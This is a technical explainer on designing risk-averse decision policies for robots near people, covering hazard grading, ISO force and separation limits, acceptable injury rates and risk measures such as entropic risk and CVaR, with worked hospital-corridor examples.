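# Designing Risk-Averse Decision Policies for Robots That Work Near People

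## What makes a robot's decisions risk-averse

A robot that works near people, whether in a hospital corridor, a factory or a kitchen, has to choose its actions before it knows what those people will do. Most of its choices are harmless, but a few could injure someone. A decision rule is risk-averse if it gives those rare, harmful outcomes more weight than a plain average would, or limits their probability. Control engineers have worked on such rules for half a century. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) traces them to a 1972 study by Howard and Matheson. Many of the risk measures now in use came later from finance, where they describe large losses on investments.

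Some hospitals already face this problem. The lift manufacturer Schindler has adapted a Swiss hospital so that robots can more easily move laundry, food, medical equipment and waste around it (Quirke, *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots*, 2026). In Moscow, six delivery robots covered more than 2,000 kilometres in two hospitals between March and early July 2026, according to the newspaper Российская газета (*В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи*, 2026).

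### From sensing to acting

A robot that works near people repeatedly senses its surroundings, predicts how nearby people will move, plans its own motion, and acts. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses into an action. One common kind of policy is model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and plans again.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, built a typical example. Their robots shared a workspace 3.5 metres square with pairs of people who were stacking blocks. The predictors worked from the last 3.2 seconds of motion and forecast the next 4.8 seconds, in steps of 0.4. The planner then scored 2,000 sampled motions against the forecast and steered towards those with a low cost. A cost is a number for how bad an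 outcome is, and here it was a weighted sum:

cost = a₁ × (distance to goal)² + a₂ × (intrusion into personal space) + a₃ × (1 if the robot leaves the workspace, otherwise 0)

The weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ set how much each term counts. The whole loop ran 50 times a second with the simplest predictors and 8 times a second with the slowest.

Nothing in this design is risk-averse yet, because the planner uses only one predicted future. One of the predictors, a neural network called the Human Scene Transformer, produces 20 possible futures with different probabilities, but the researchers gave the planner only one sample from the most likely one. That was reasonable in a study that compared predictors at a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, but the plan would usually not account for a one-in-fifty chance that a person suddenly turns back.

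When the planner keeps several possible futures, each policy has a probability distribution of costs, which lists the possible costs and the chance of each. The high-cost end of the distribution is its tail. In the notation of Akella and colleagues, X is the uncertain cost and ρ is a risk measure, a rule that turns the distribution into one number. The designer either looks for the policy with the smallest ρ(X) or accepts any policy that keeps ρ(X) below a limit r. The average cost is one choice of ρ, and the highest possible cost is another.

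### A meeting in a corridor

Suppose a hospital delivery robot meets a person walking the other way down a corridor. It can pass quickly, pass slowly, or wait until the person has gone by. The figures below are illustrative, and the losses combine delay and harm on one scale.

| Action | Usual outcome | Rare outcome | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fast | No contact: cost 1 (99.5%) | Hard contact: cost 400 (0.5%) | 2.995 | 400 |
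| Pass slowly | No contact: cost 4 (98%) | Light contact: cost 20 (2%) | 4.32 | 20 |
| Wait | Delay: cost 10 (certain) | None | 10 | 10 |

Each average is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. For passing fast, that is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 400 = 2.995. Two-thirds of this average comes from an event that happens once in 200 meetings. Over 1,000 meetings, a robot that always passes fast would make about five hard contacts on average, and one that always passes slowly would make about 20 light ones. A robot that always waits would make no contact but would deliver late.

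### Where the uncertainty comes from

The probabilities in the table combine several things that can go wrong. The most obvious is that people are hard to predict. *Robotic Motion Planning in Dynamic, Cluttered, Uncertain Environments* (Du Toit and Burdick, 2010) gives the example of a service robot carrying food through a cafeteria at lunchtime, where each person may follow different rules about who gives way. Many planners rely on people to do their share to avoid collisions. Stratton and colleagues tested this with 80 participants, scoring how much each party's movements helped to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for moving towards one. At the Michigan site, which used a small robot, people averaged −0.04 and the robot 0.03. In Toulouse, with a robot about nine times as heavy, people averaged 0.02 and the robot 0.18. The participants had a task to finish in a very tight space,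 so I would not treat these numbers as typical of a hospital.

The robot can also be mistaken about the present. *Planning Under Uncertainty* (LaValle, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty about an action's outcome from uncertainty about the current state, which the robot has to infer from its sensors and memory. The robot may not see a person standing behind an open door, and a crowd can hide the landmarks it uses to locate itself, a difficulty that *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) addresses. The block-stacking experiments avoided this problem because a motion-capture system gave the robot everyone's position.

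The robot's own motion is also uncertain. Wheels slip on a wet floor, and a full laundry cart takes longer to stop than an empty one. A robot could predict a person's path perfectly and still hit them because it braked late. Engineers write the robot's next state as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)), where x is the state, u is the command and d is a random disturbance that accounts for differences between the model and the real robot.

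### Known and unknown odds

The table gives the chance of a hard contact as exactly 0.5%, but engineers rarely know such a probability exactly. Randomness with known odds, like the roll of a fair die, is called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance of the odds is called epistemic uncertainty. Majumdar and Pavone's *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* uses the term "ambiguity" for situations in which the distribution itself is uncertain.

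This ignorance can change the robot's decision in the corridor. Passing fast has the lowest average cost only if the chance of hard contact is below about 0.83%. If passes are independent, a robot with a true rate of 0.83% would get through 200 fast passes without hard contact almost one time in five. So 200 clean passes are weak evidence that passing fast is better even on average. More passes would narrow the estimate if they came from similar conditions, but a contact rate measured in a staff corridor may poorly predict the rate in a ward where patients are relearning to walk after surgery.

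LaValle's *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* (2020) warns that, without data, conclusions based on treating every possibility as equally likely are dangerous. Majumdar and Pavone describe a more cautious option, in which the designer keeps a set of plausible distributions and plans for whichever gives the highest average cost. If the chance of hard contact could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%, the designer would use 1%. The average cost of passing fast then rises to 4.99, above the 4.32 for passing slowly.

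Some risk-averse methods deal only with randomness. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes how to train robots with a mobile base and an arm to avoid severe outcomes. The method assumes that its learned cost distribution is correct. The paper lists this as a limitation and calls aversion to epistemic uncertainty "vital" for real conditions that differ from those in training.

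### Averages and worst cases

Even with perfect knowledge of the odds, the designer still has to decide how to compare the three actions. The traditional choice is to compare their average costs. The average gives the cost per meeting over a long run, which is sensible to minimise when costs are small and spread evenly. However, *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Chapman, 2022) points out that very different distributions can share one average. If the table included an action that cost 2.995 every time and never hurt anyone, a robot that compares averages would be indifferent between that action and passing fast, but the walker would not be. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the average behaviour of a self-driving car is not to crash.

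One could reply that the cost assigned to injury is too low. If the cost of a hard contact is raised from 400 to anything above 665, passing slowly has the lower average cost. This works for a single decision, and an observer could not tell the result from risk aversion. Majumdar and Pavone object that adjusting costs this way can quickly turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless changes can make the robot behave irrationally. The new cost would also apply to every other decision that involves a hard contact, whether or not the designer had those in mind. I still think the reply has some force, since any risk measure depends on someone having set the costs sensibly first.

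The opposite approach is to assume the worst. The robot finds the highest possible cost of each action and takes the action for which it is lowest. In the corridor it waits, because 10 is less than 20 or 400. The robot ignores probabilities, so it would still wait if a hard contact happened once in a billion passes. LaValle's *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (2020) compares this to choosing between one euro in cash and a friend's cheque for 1,000 euros. The cheque might bounce, so the worst-case choice is the euro, however rich and reliable the friend is.

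LaValle also argues that worst-case reasoning has probabilities built into it, because for almost any such decision, some set of probabilities would make a comparison of averages give the same choice. For the waiting robot, waiting has the lowest average only if the chance of hard contact when passing fast is above about 2.3% and the chance of light contact when passing slowly is above 37.5%. In the table, these chances are 0.5% and 2%.

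The drawback of this caution is clear in a busy corridor, where there is nearly always another walker. Majumdar and Pavone write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". In dense crowds, a planner may find every way forward unsafe and stop, which *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* calls the freezing robot problem. Stopping doesn't guarantee safety either, because a walker can stumble into a stationary robot. If the designer admits even a tiny chance of a hard contact under every action, all three actions have a worst case of 400 and the rule gives no reason to prefer any of them.

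The designer can avoid this by leaving very unlikely events out of the model, but then the guarantee covers only the events that remain. LaValle's example is a sonar that sometimes misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. Including errors that large in the model makes the sensor useless for worst-case planning, but excluding them means the promised safety may fail in practice. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, credit worst-case planning with tremendous success in aerospace. They consider it suitable where engineers can bound the disturbances with enough certainty, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. It is much less promising around people in a corridor, because it is hard to set useful bounds on what they might do.

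In the corridor, comparing averages favours passing fast and comparing worst cases favours waiting. Neither favours passing slowly, though many people would probably do that. Risk-averse methods fall between these two approaches. Wang and Chapman propose that a risk-averse algorithm for an autonomous system is one that prefers cost distributions with particular features, which reflect a desire to reduce harm. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a risk-averse person prefers less uncertainty and so would wait, since the cost of waiting is certain. The proposed definition leaves open which features to prefer. A designer might look at the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes (conditional value at risk), weight high costs exponentially (entropic risk) or cap the probability of a collision (a chance constraint), and these can favour different actions.

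To build a risk-averse policy, engineers first decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. They then choose a risk measure and work out how to apply it over thousands of decisions. They also need predictions of what people will do, with a known error rate, a planner or training method that uses the chosen measure, and a check on each command before the robot carries it out. Finally, they test the policy in simulation and then with people to see whether it is fit for use.

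## Defining harm and setting the acceptable risk

A planner can compare risks only after someone has decided what counts as harm, how bad each kind is and how often it is acceptable. Designers express these decisions as penalties, which let the robot trade harm against delay, and as limits, which rule out an action however much time it would save.

### Listing and grading hazards

Designers of factory robots start from ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including tools, workpieces and program. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. Part 2 now refers designers to ISO 12100, a general machinery standard, for the risk assessment method, but it lists 22 kinds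 of task that they must consider, from commissioning to disposal. The 2011 edition listed 10.

The long list is useful because people get hurt outside normal operation. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes a 1984 accident in the United States. A worker crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot, which he had apparently judged safe, crushed him. A designer who considered only the gripper's path would have missed this hazard. The risk also depends on what the robot handles. ISO (2025) contrasts a robot that handles a hot metal bolt with one that handles a box of paper tissues.

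The next step is to grade the injuries. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses two grades: slight injuries, which normally heal, and serious ones, which are permanent or fatal. Crash researchers often use the finer Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (usually fatal). For a hospital delivery robot, part of the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Treatment in the policy |
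|---|---|---|
| Robot blocks a doorway | Delay | Cost per second |
| Robot passes very close | Alarm | Cost that rises as distance falls |
| Wheel catches a foot | Bruise or broken toe | Speed limit near people |
| Robot pins someone to a wall | Crushing | Limit on force and pressure |
| Robot unbalances a frail patient | Broken hip | Cap on the probability of any contact |

For costs that depend on distance, *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis et al., 2025) uses a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 when the person is beyond the robot's reach and 1 at a minimum safe distance, which must be at least the robot's speed times its stopping time. For a robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and stops in 0.8 seconds, that distance must be at least 1.2 metres. Distance alone doesn't show how bad a contact would be, so the designer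 also needs a measure of severity.

### Limiting the force of a contact

Speed strongly affects severity. A robot of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². For a 60 kg robot, this is 67.5 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 7.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second. Slowing to a third of the speed removes eight-ninths of the energy and adds about 27 seconds to a trip down a 20-metre corridor.

How much of this energy goes into the person depends on whether they can move away. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain the usual model, in which the robot and the body part are two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring between them for the soft tissue. The tissue is most compressed at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. The energy stored in it is then:

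E = ½ × (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H) × v²

For the leg of a standing person, engineers set the effective mass m_H to the full body weight of 75 kg, because the person cannot pull the leg away. A 60 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second then puts 37.5 joules into the leg tissue. A forearm has an effective mass of 2 kg, so its tissue absorbs about 2.2 joules if the arm is free to recoil. If a wall holds the forearm in place, the tissue absorbs all 67.5 joules of the robot's kinetic energy, 31 times as much.

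Energy is still an incomplete measure of harm. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different effects. The standard limits therefore apply to force and pressure, a method called power and force limiting. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad surfaces such as a padded arm.

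These limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers applied slow, sustained pressure to 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the level at which pain began. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO doubled the limits, except for the face, skull and forehead. It published them in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and carried them over unchanged into Part 2 of the 2025 standard. The limits are in an annex that gives guidance, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

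To use a force limit F_max, the designer turns it into a speed. If k is the stiffness of the tissue, the highest safe speed before impact is:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Zanella and colleagues calculated such speeds for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, without a tool or load. The speeds below are averages over many arm positions and directions of movement. The last column shows the speeds after applying their percentage reductions for a trapped body part.

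| Body part | Free to recoil (m/s) | Trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Lower leg | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Hand or fingers | 2.21 | 0.57 |

A robot that cannot detect which body part it might hit has to use the limit for the face. If it must also allow for the person being trapped, and its designer uses the standard's simple estimate of the arm's mass, the speed limit falls to 0.10 metres per second, about 5% of the speed allowed near a free hand. Many workplaces accept a similar reduction in speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes how engineers typically fix one speed that suits the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace.

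The limits are cautious in one respect, since pain normally starts before injury. Zanella and colleagues defend them partly because data on mild injuries barely exist. Most injury thresholds come from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents. But the limits may be too loose for trapped body parts, because the standard method still uses a model in which the body part can recoil. According to the review, this may underestimate the risk, especially for the neck, arms and hands. Healthy adults are also a poor guide to patients with fragile bones. A push too gentle to hurt can still make an unsteady person fall, so the hazard table caps the probability of any contact with a frail patient.

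### Keeping a protective distance

The other standard method, speed and separation monitoring, aims to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. The robot must keep at least a protective separation distance S_p from the person. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The figures below are for a small UR5 arm and come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026). The person moves at up to 0.8 metres per second and the robot at up to 0.3. The robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop. The braking distance is calculated for a robot that slows at a steady rate.

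| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 0.184 |
| S_r | Robot's movement before it brakes | 0.3 × 0.08 | 0.024 |
| S_s | Robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.023 |
| C | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | Given | 0.080 |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Given | 0.020 |
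| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | Given | 0.020 |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 0.351 |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. The researchers assumed a walking speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the speeds that a related standard, ISO 13855, sets for placing sensors: 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. At these speeds, the UR5's distance rises to 0.53 and 0.63 metres. A running person moves faster still, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about people, as a force limit does.

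The distance a robot must keep from people also depends on the robot's condition. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the required distance starts at about 1.90 metres. The robot's reaction then slows by 60 milliseconds, its brakes weaken and its sensor readings become less certain. These changes increase the distance to about 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person standing 2 metres away, who was just far enough before, is now 0.86 metres too close.

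A walking humanoid robot cannot always stop at once without falling. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that stopping time depends on the balancing policy and the phase of the step. The engineers could only use the longest stopping time they had measured, and they describe the distance calculated from it as bounded rather than certified.

The simplest installations stop the robot when a person crosses a light curtain, but designers can also vary the robot's speed with the person's distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot moves at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. According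 to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the robot can keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away if sensors track the person's body continuously.

As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows, both methods end up as caps on the robot's speed. Solving the separation formula for speed gives the cap at any distance S:

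v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T is its reaction time and C now includes all the sensing margins. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², with a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1.33 m/s when the person is 2 metres away and up to 0.61 m/s when they are 1 metre away. It must stand still within 0.36 metres. A delivery robot under this rule would often have to stop in a narrow corridor, so its designer might allow slow movement at close range and rely on contact limits there.

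### From an hourly rate to a single encounter

Neither method determines how many injuries are acceptable. Engineers usually state such a tolerance as a rate per hour. For example, ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of safety functions, and its level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. IBF Solutions lists this as the default level for a robot's protective stop. A failed stop injures someone only if a person is in the way, so the injury rate from failed stops should be lower than the failure rate.

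A planner, however, decides what to do in one encounter at a time. Suppose the tolerance is one injury per million hours and the robot meets 30 people an hour. The allowance per encounter is:

(1 / 1,000,000) / 30 = 0.000000033

The acceptable risk averages about 3 in 100 million per encounter, but the designer need not spread it evenly. If one encounter in ten happens at a blind corner and the rest carry almost no risk, each corner encounter may carry a risk of about 3 in 10 million.

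The limit on contacts can be much higher than the limit on injuries, because most contacts do no harm. If one contact in 1,000 caused an injury, the robot could touch someone in about one encounter in 30,000. The 0.5% chance of hard contact in the corridor example would far exceed that limit, with about one hard contact every seven hours.

Many planners use a threshold of 5%, but its meaning depends on the risk measure. In a chance constraint, it is often the highest allowed probability that the robot's predicted position overlaps a safety margin around a person's predicted position. The planner may apply this cap to a single step of a plan that it will soon replace, and the section on applying a risk limit over many decisions explains how such steps add up. In conditional value at risk, 5% is the share of worst outcomes that the planner averages, and even a policy that never touches anybody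 has a worst 5%. Neither threshold is the chance of injury in each encounter. If that chance were 5%, the robot would injure three people every two hours.

To connect a 5% cap to the injury tolerance, the designer needs two more probabilities:

P(injury) = P(margin crossed) × P(contact if crossed) × P(injury if contact)

If the robot crossed the margin in 5% of encounters, the other two probabilities would have to multiply to less than about 7 in 10 million. One contact per 1,000 crossings and one injury per 1,500 contacts would just meet this limit. Braking, soft covers, low speed and the person's own reactions help reduce these two probabilities, but the designer has to measure them. Without those measurements, the designer can't tell what injury rate would result from changing the threshold from 5% to 1%.

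### Who sets the tolerance and who bears the risk

For factory robots, committees decide much of what counts as harm and acceptable risk. ISO reports that manufacturers, integrators, safety bodies, employers and employees' representatives such as trade unions had the chance to help draft its standard. The company that installs the robot then assesses the risks that remain. ISO's list of groups does not include patients or visitors, which fits the standard's scope, since ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. A hospital can use the standard's calculations, but they were meant for working adults. Research offers limited help so far. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoids and found that standards lag behind the technology.

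A rate per hour or per encounter also doesn't show how much risk each person bears. A nurse who meets the robot 20 times a shift and works 200 shifts a year has 4,000 encounters. If the chance of injury is 3.3 in 100 million per encounter, the nurse's yearly chance is about 1 in 7,500, while a visitor who meets the robot once has a chance of 1 in 30 million. The hospital saves labour and bears none of the physical risk.

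Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, present a planner that divides risk among road users. It estimates the risk to each person as the probability of a collision times the expected harm. It combines five principles: reduce the total risk, prioritise the person who is worst off, treat people equally, account for responsibility for the danger, and keep risk below an acceptable maximum. The researchers analysed the effects of these principles in 2,000 traffic scenarios.

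The principles can conflict. Suppose one path exposes a nurse and a patient to a risk of 1 in 100 million each, and another exposes only the patient, to 1.8 in 100 million. The second path has the lower total risk, but the first is better for the worst-off person and spreads the risk more equally. People have to choose the weights the algorithm uses to settle such conflicts. The principle of responsibility is particularly hard to apply in a hospital, because a confused patient who steps in front of a robot has not accepted some of the danger in the way that a driver who runs a red light arguably has.

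### Putting a price on injury

Majumdar and Pavone begin their theory of risk by assuming that all costs are measured in money. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires each owner to deposit enough to cover the costs the robot may cause. The deposit is ρ(X), so a more cautious agency requires a larger one. This gives the values of ρ a concrete meaning and links them to insurance.

One objection is that a deposit compensates people without protecting them. A patient with a broken hip may receive the money and never walk well again. Prices for harm can also be unfair. If they were based on lost earnings, a robot that minimised cost would hit a pensioner to avoid hitting a surgeon. Designers can avoid this unfairness by using one value for everyone, as governments do when they assess safety rules. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at about 13 million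 dollars, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk.

A cost-benefit test can allow too much risk even when it uses a fair price for a death. At 13 million dollars per death, a risk of one death per million hours costs 13 dollars an hour. A robot that saved 30 dollars an hour in wages would pass the test, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would kill about five people a year.

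The best argument for putting a price on harm is that a designer who refuses to do so usually sets one anyway. In the corridor example, penalties of 400 for a hard contact and 10 for waiting treat one hard contact as being as bad as 40 waits. Stating this trade-off in money lets other people challenge it. The argument is good for delay and minor harm, where some trade-off is unavoidable. For serious injury, a separate limit on risk is safer because no amount of time saved can then justify exceeding it.

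### Learning attitudes to risk from people

Designers can also infer how much risk people accept by observing their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a cost function from a person's choices, usually by assuming that the person minimises average cost. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a person plans for the worst of a set of probability distributions, like the corridor designer who assumed the highest plausible chance of hard contact. The person is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true distribution, and plans for the worst outcome if it contains every possible distribution. Each observed choice rules out some sets, so the algorithm narrows down the person's attitude to risk.

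The researchers tested the method on ten people in a simulated driving game. It reproduced driving styles from nearly risk-neutral to highly risk-averse and matched the participants' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model. The result supports the method as a description of drivers, but it doesn't settle whether a robot should copy them, since a crash in a game hurts nobody and the ten drivers differed in how much risk they took.

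Another problem is whose risk the choices reveal. A porter who hurries a trolley round a corner shows how much danger to others the porter will accept under time pressure. Designers could instead study the people who would be exposed, for example by letting patients choose how closely a robot passes them. But people may react to unfamiliar odds in ways a designer would not want to copy. Majumdar and Pavone cite experiments in which people avoid options with unknown probabilities more strongly than standard theories of rational choice predict. In a robot, the same tendency might be sensible caution or cause needless delay.

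Defenders of learned preferences can argue that the alternative is an engineer's preferences, which are no more representative and harder to inspect. This argument is fair for matters such as passing distance and speed, where people have experience and can say what they like, but much weaker for rare injuries. A person's driving style doesn't show whether they would accept a risk of 3 in 10 million or only 3 in 100 million, though over a million hours of robot work the higher risk would injure nine more people.

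## Choosing a measure of risk

In the corridor example, the robot can pass fast (usual cost 1, with a 0.5% chance of a hard contact costing 400), pass slowly (usual cost 4, with a 2% chance of a light contact costing 20) or wait (cost 10 every time). Passing fast has the lowest average cost, and waiting has the lowest maximum cost. Other measures of risk fall between the average and the maximum. Some transform the costs before averaging them, some use only the worst part of the distribution, and some change the weights of the probabilities. Any of the three actions can be the best choice, depending on the measure.

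### Transforming the costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice. A decision maker assigns a utility to every outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility. For a robot, it is easier to use a disutility φ(x), which rises with the cost x, and minimise its average. The robot is risk-averse if φ is convex, meaning that each extra unit of cost adds more disutility than the one before.

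Squaring the costs is a simple example. The average squared cost is 801 for passing fast, 23.7 for passing slowly and 100 for waiting, so the robot passes slowly. The square roots of these averages, 28.3, 4.87 and 10, are in the original units. Each root is a certainty equivalent, φ⁻¹(E[φ(X)]), the certain cost that would be just as bad as the gamble. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) describes it as the most that a rational risk-averse person would pay for insurance against the gamble.

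Control engineers have mostly used an exponential, φ(x) = exp(σx). Its certainty equivalent is the entropic risk:

ρ(X) = (1/σ) log E[exp(σX)]

This measure approaches the average cost as σ falls to zero and the highest cost as σ grows. At σ = 0.01, its value for passing fast is 100 × log(0.995 × e^0.01 + 0.005 × e^4), or about 24.5. The value is 4.35 for passing slowly and 10 for waiting, so the robot passes slowly. It would also do so for any σ between about 0.0024 and 0.38.

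*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) notes that only linear and exponential utilities give a concave certainty equivalent for rewards, so the certainty equivalent of a mix of two rewards is never worse than the weighted average of their separate certainty equivalents. According to *RAPTOR* (2021), entropic risk, which uses the exponential, is also the only measure of its kind that splits into one-step calculations. This helps with time consistency, which the next section covers.

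Engineers often explain entropic risk through a simpler measure, mean-variance, which is the average plus a multiple β of the variance. For small σ:

(1/σ) log E[exp(σX)] ≈ E[X] + (σ/2) × Var(X)

At σ = 0.01, the approximation matches the exact value to two decimal places for passing slowly, which has a variance of 5.02. Passing fast has a variance of 792, and the approximation gives 6.96, less than a third of the exact 24.5. The error is large because the exponential curves sharply between a cost of 1 and a cost of 400. The approximation is therefore poor when the possible outcomes include a rare, severe injury.

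Smith and Chapman argue that σ is hard to interpret and choose outside the range where the approximation holds, because entropic risk then combines infinitely many features of the distribution. In Chapman's example of a simulated thermostat, the cost depended on how far the temperature strayed from 20–21 °C. More risk-averse settings of σ could increase both the average cost and its variance, so a designer who accepted a slightly higher average to reduce variation could get more variation instead.

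### Using the tail

Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most α. With α at 5%, it is 1 for passing fast, 4 for passing slowly and 10 for waiting, so the robot passes fast. The hard contact would have no effect even at a cost of 400 million, because its probability is only 0.5%. Changing α does not help much, because in this corridor the robot passes fast at any α of 0.5% or more, waits at any smaller α, and never passes slowly.

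A chance constraint is closely related to VaR. Majumdar and Pavone explain that requiring VaR to be at most zero is the same as requiring the probability of a positive cost to be at most α. Suppose the robot minimises its average cost but may touch someone in no more than 1% of meetings. Passing slowly leads to contact in 2% of meetings, which breaks this limit, while passing fast meets it. The limit rules out the gentler action because a brush on the sleeve and a broken hip both count as contact. The designer can fix this by limiting hard contacts instead. A 0.1% limit on those rules out passing fast, so the robot passes slowly. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for outcomes that vary in severity.

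Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For passing fast, the worst 10% consists of the 0.5% with a hard contact and another 9.5% with the usual cost:

(0.005 × 400 + 0.095 × 1) / 0.10 = 20.95

The average over the worst 10% of outcomes is (0.02 × 20 + 0.08 × 4) / 0.10 = 7.2 for passing slowly and 10 for waiting, so the robot passes slowly. Over the worst 5%, the three averages are 40.9, 10.4 and 10, so the robot waits, but by a small margin. It would pass slowly at any tail fraction between about 5.3% and 56%.

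Software usually calculates CVaR in another way, by looking for the threshold z that gives the lowest value of:

z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / α

For passing slowly with α at 10%, the best threshold is 4, and the result is again 4 + 0.02 × 16 / 0.10 = 7.2. This formula is useful because it needs only an ordinary average over all outcomes.

CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same tail fraction, so a limit on CVaR also guarantees a chance constraint. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this fact and recommends tail measures for distributions that are lopsided or have several peaks. Predictions of pedestrian movement often have several peaks. For example, someone approaching a junction may turn left or right, and their average predicted position lies between the two paths, where they are unlikely to walk.

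Akella and colleagues describe a stricter measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), an upper bound on CVaR. It is the lowest value of (1/z) log(E[exp(zX)] / α) over all positive z. With α at 10%, EVaR is about 226, 15.8 and 10, so the robot waits, whereas under CVaR it would pass slowly.

### Changing the weights of probabilities

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, orders outcomes from worst to best and gives the bad ones more weight than their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that does this with a function r(p), the weight on the best share p of outcomes. With r(p) = p² and the costs left as they are, passing fast gives:

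400 − 0.995² × (400 − 1) = 4.98

Passing slowly gives 4.63 and waiting gives 10, so the robot passes slowly. With p², each figure is the average cost of the worse of two independent meetings. CVaR belongs to the same family. Starting from the worst outcome, it multiplies probabilities by 1/α until the weights add up to one, and gives all other outcomes a weight of zero.

Cumulative prospect theory is a model of how people actually choose. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, and it gives extra weight to rare outcomes, good and bad. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, give a common weight function:

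w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

With η = 0.7, a probability of 0.5% gets a weight of 2.4%, and 2% gets 6.0%. If the reference point is a cost of zero and losses count in proportion to their size, the corridor figures are 10.5, 4.96 and 10, so the robot passes slowly. A different reference point could change this choice. If the designer set it at 10, an uneventful pass would count as a gain and only a contact would count as a loss.

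Markowitz and colleagues compared three training objectives for a simulated robot that had to cross a space with ten pedestrians who could not see it. The robot earned reward for progress and lost a little at each time step. A collision ended the run but carried no separate penalty. They tested each trained robot 5,000 times.

| Training objective | Average reward | Reward at the worst 1% mark | Reached the goal without collision |
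|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| CVaR over the worst 25% | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| Prospect theory | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |

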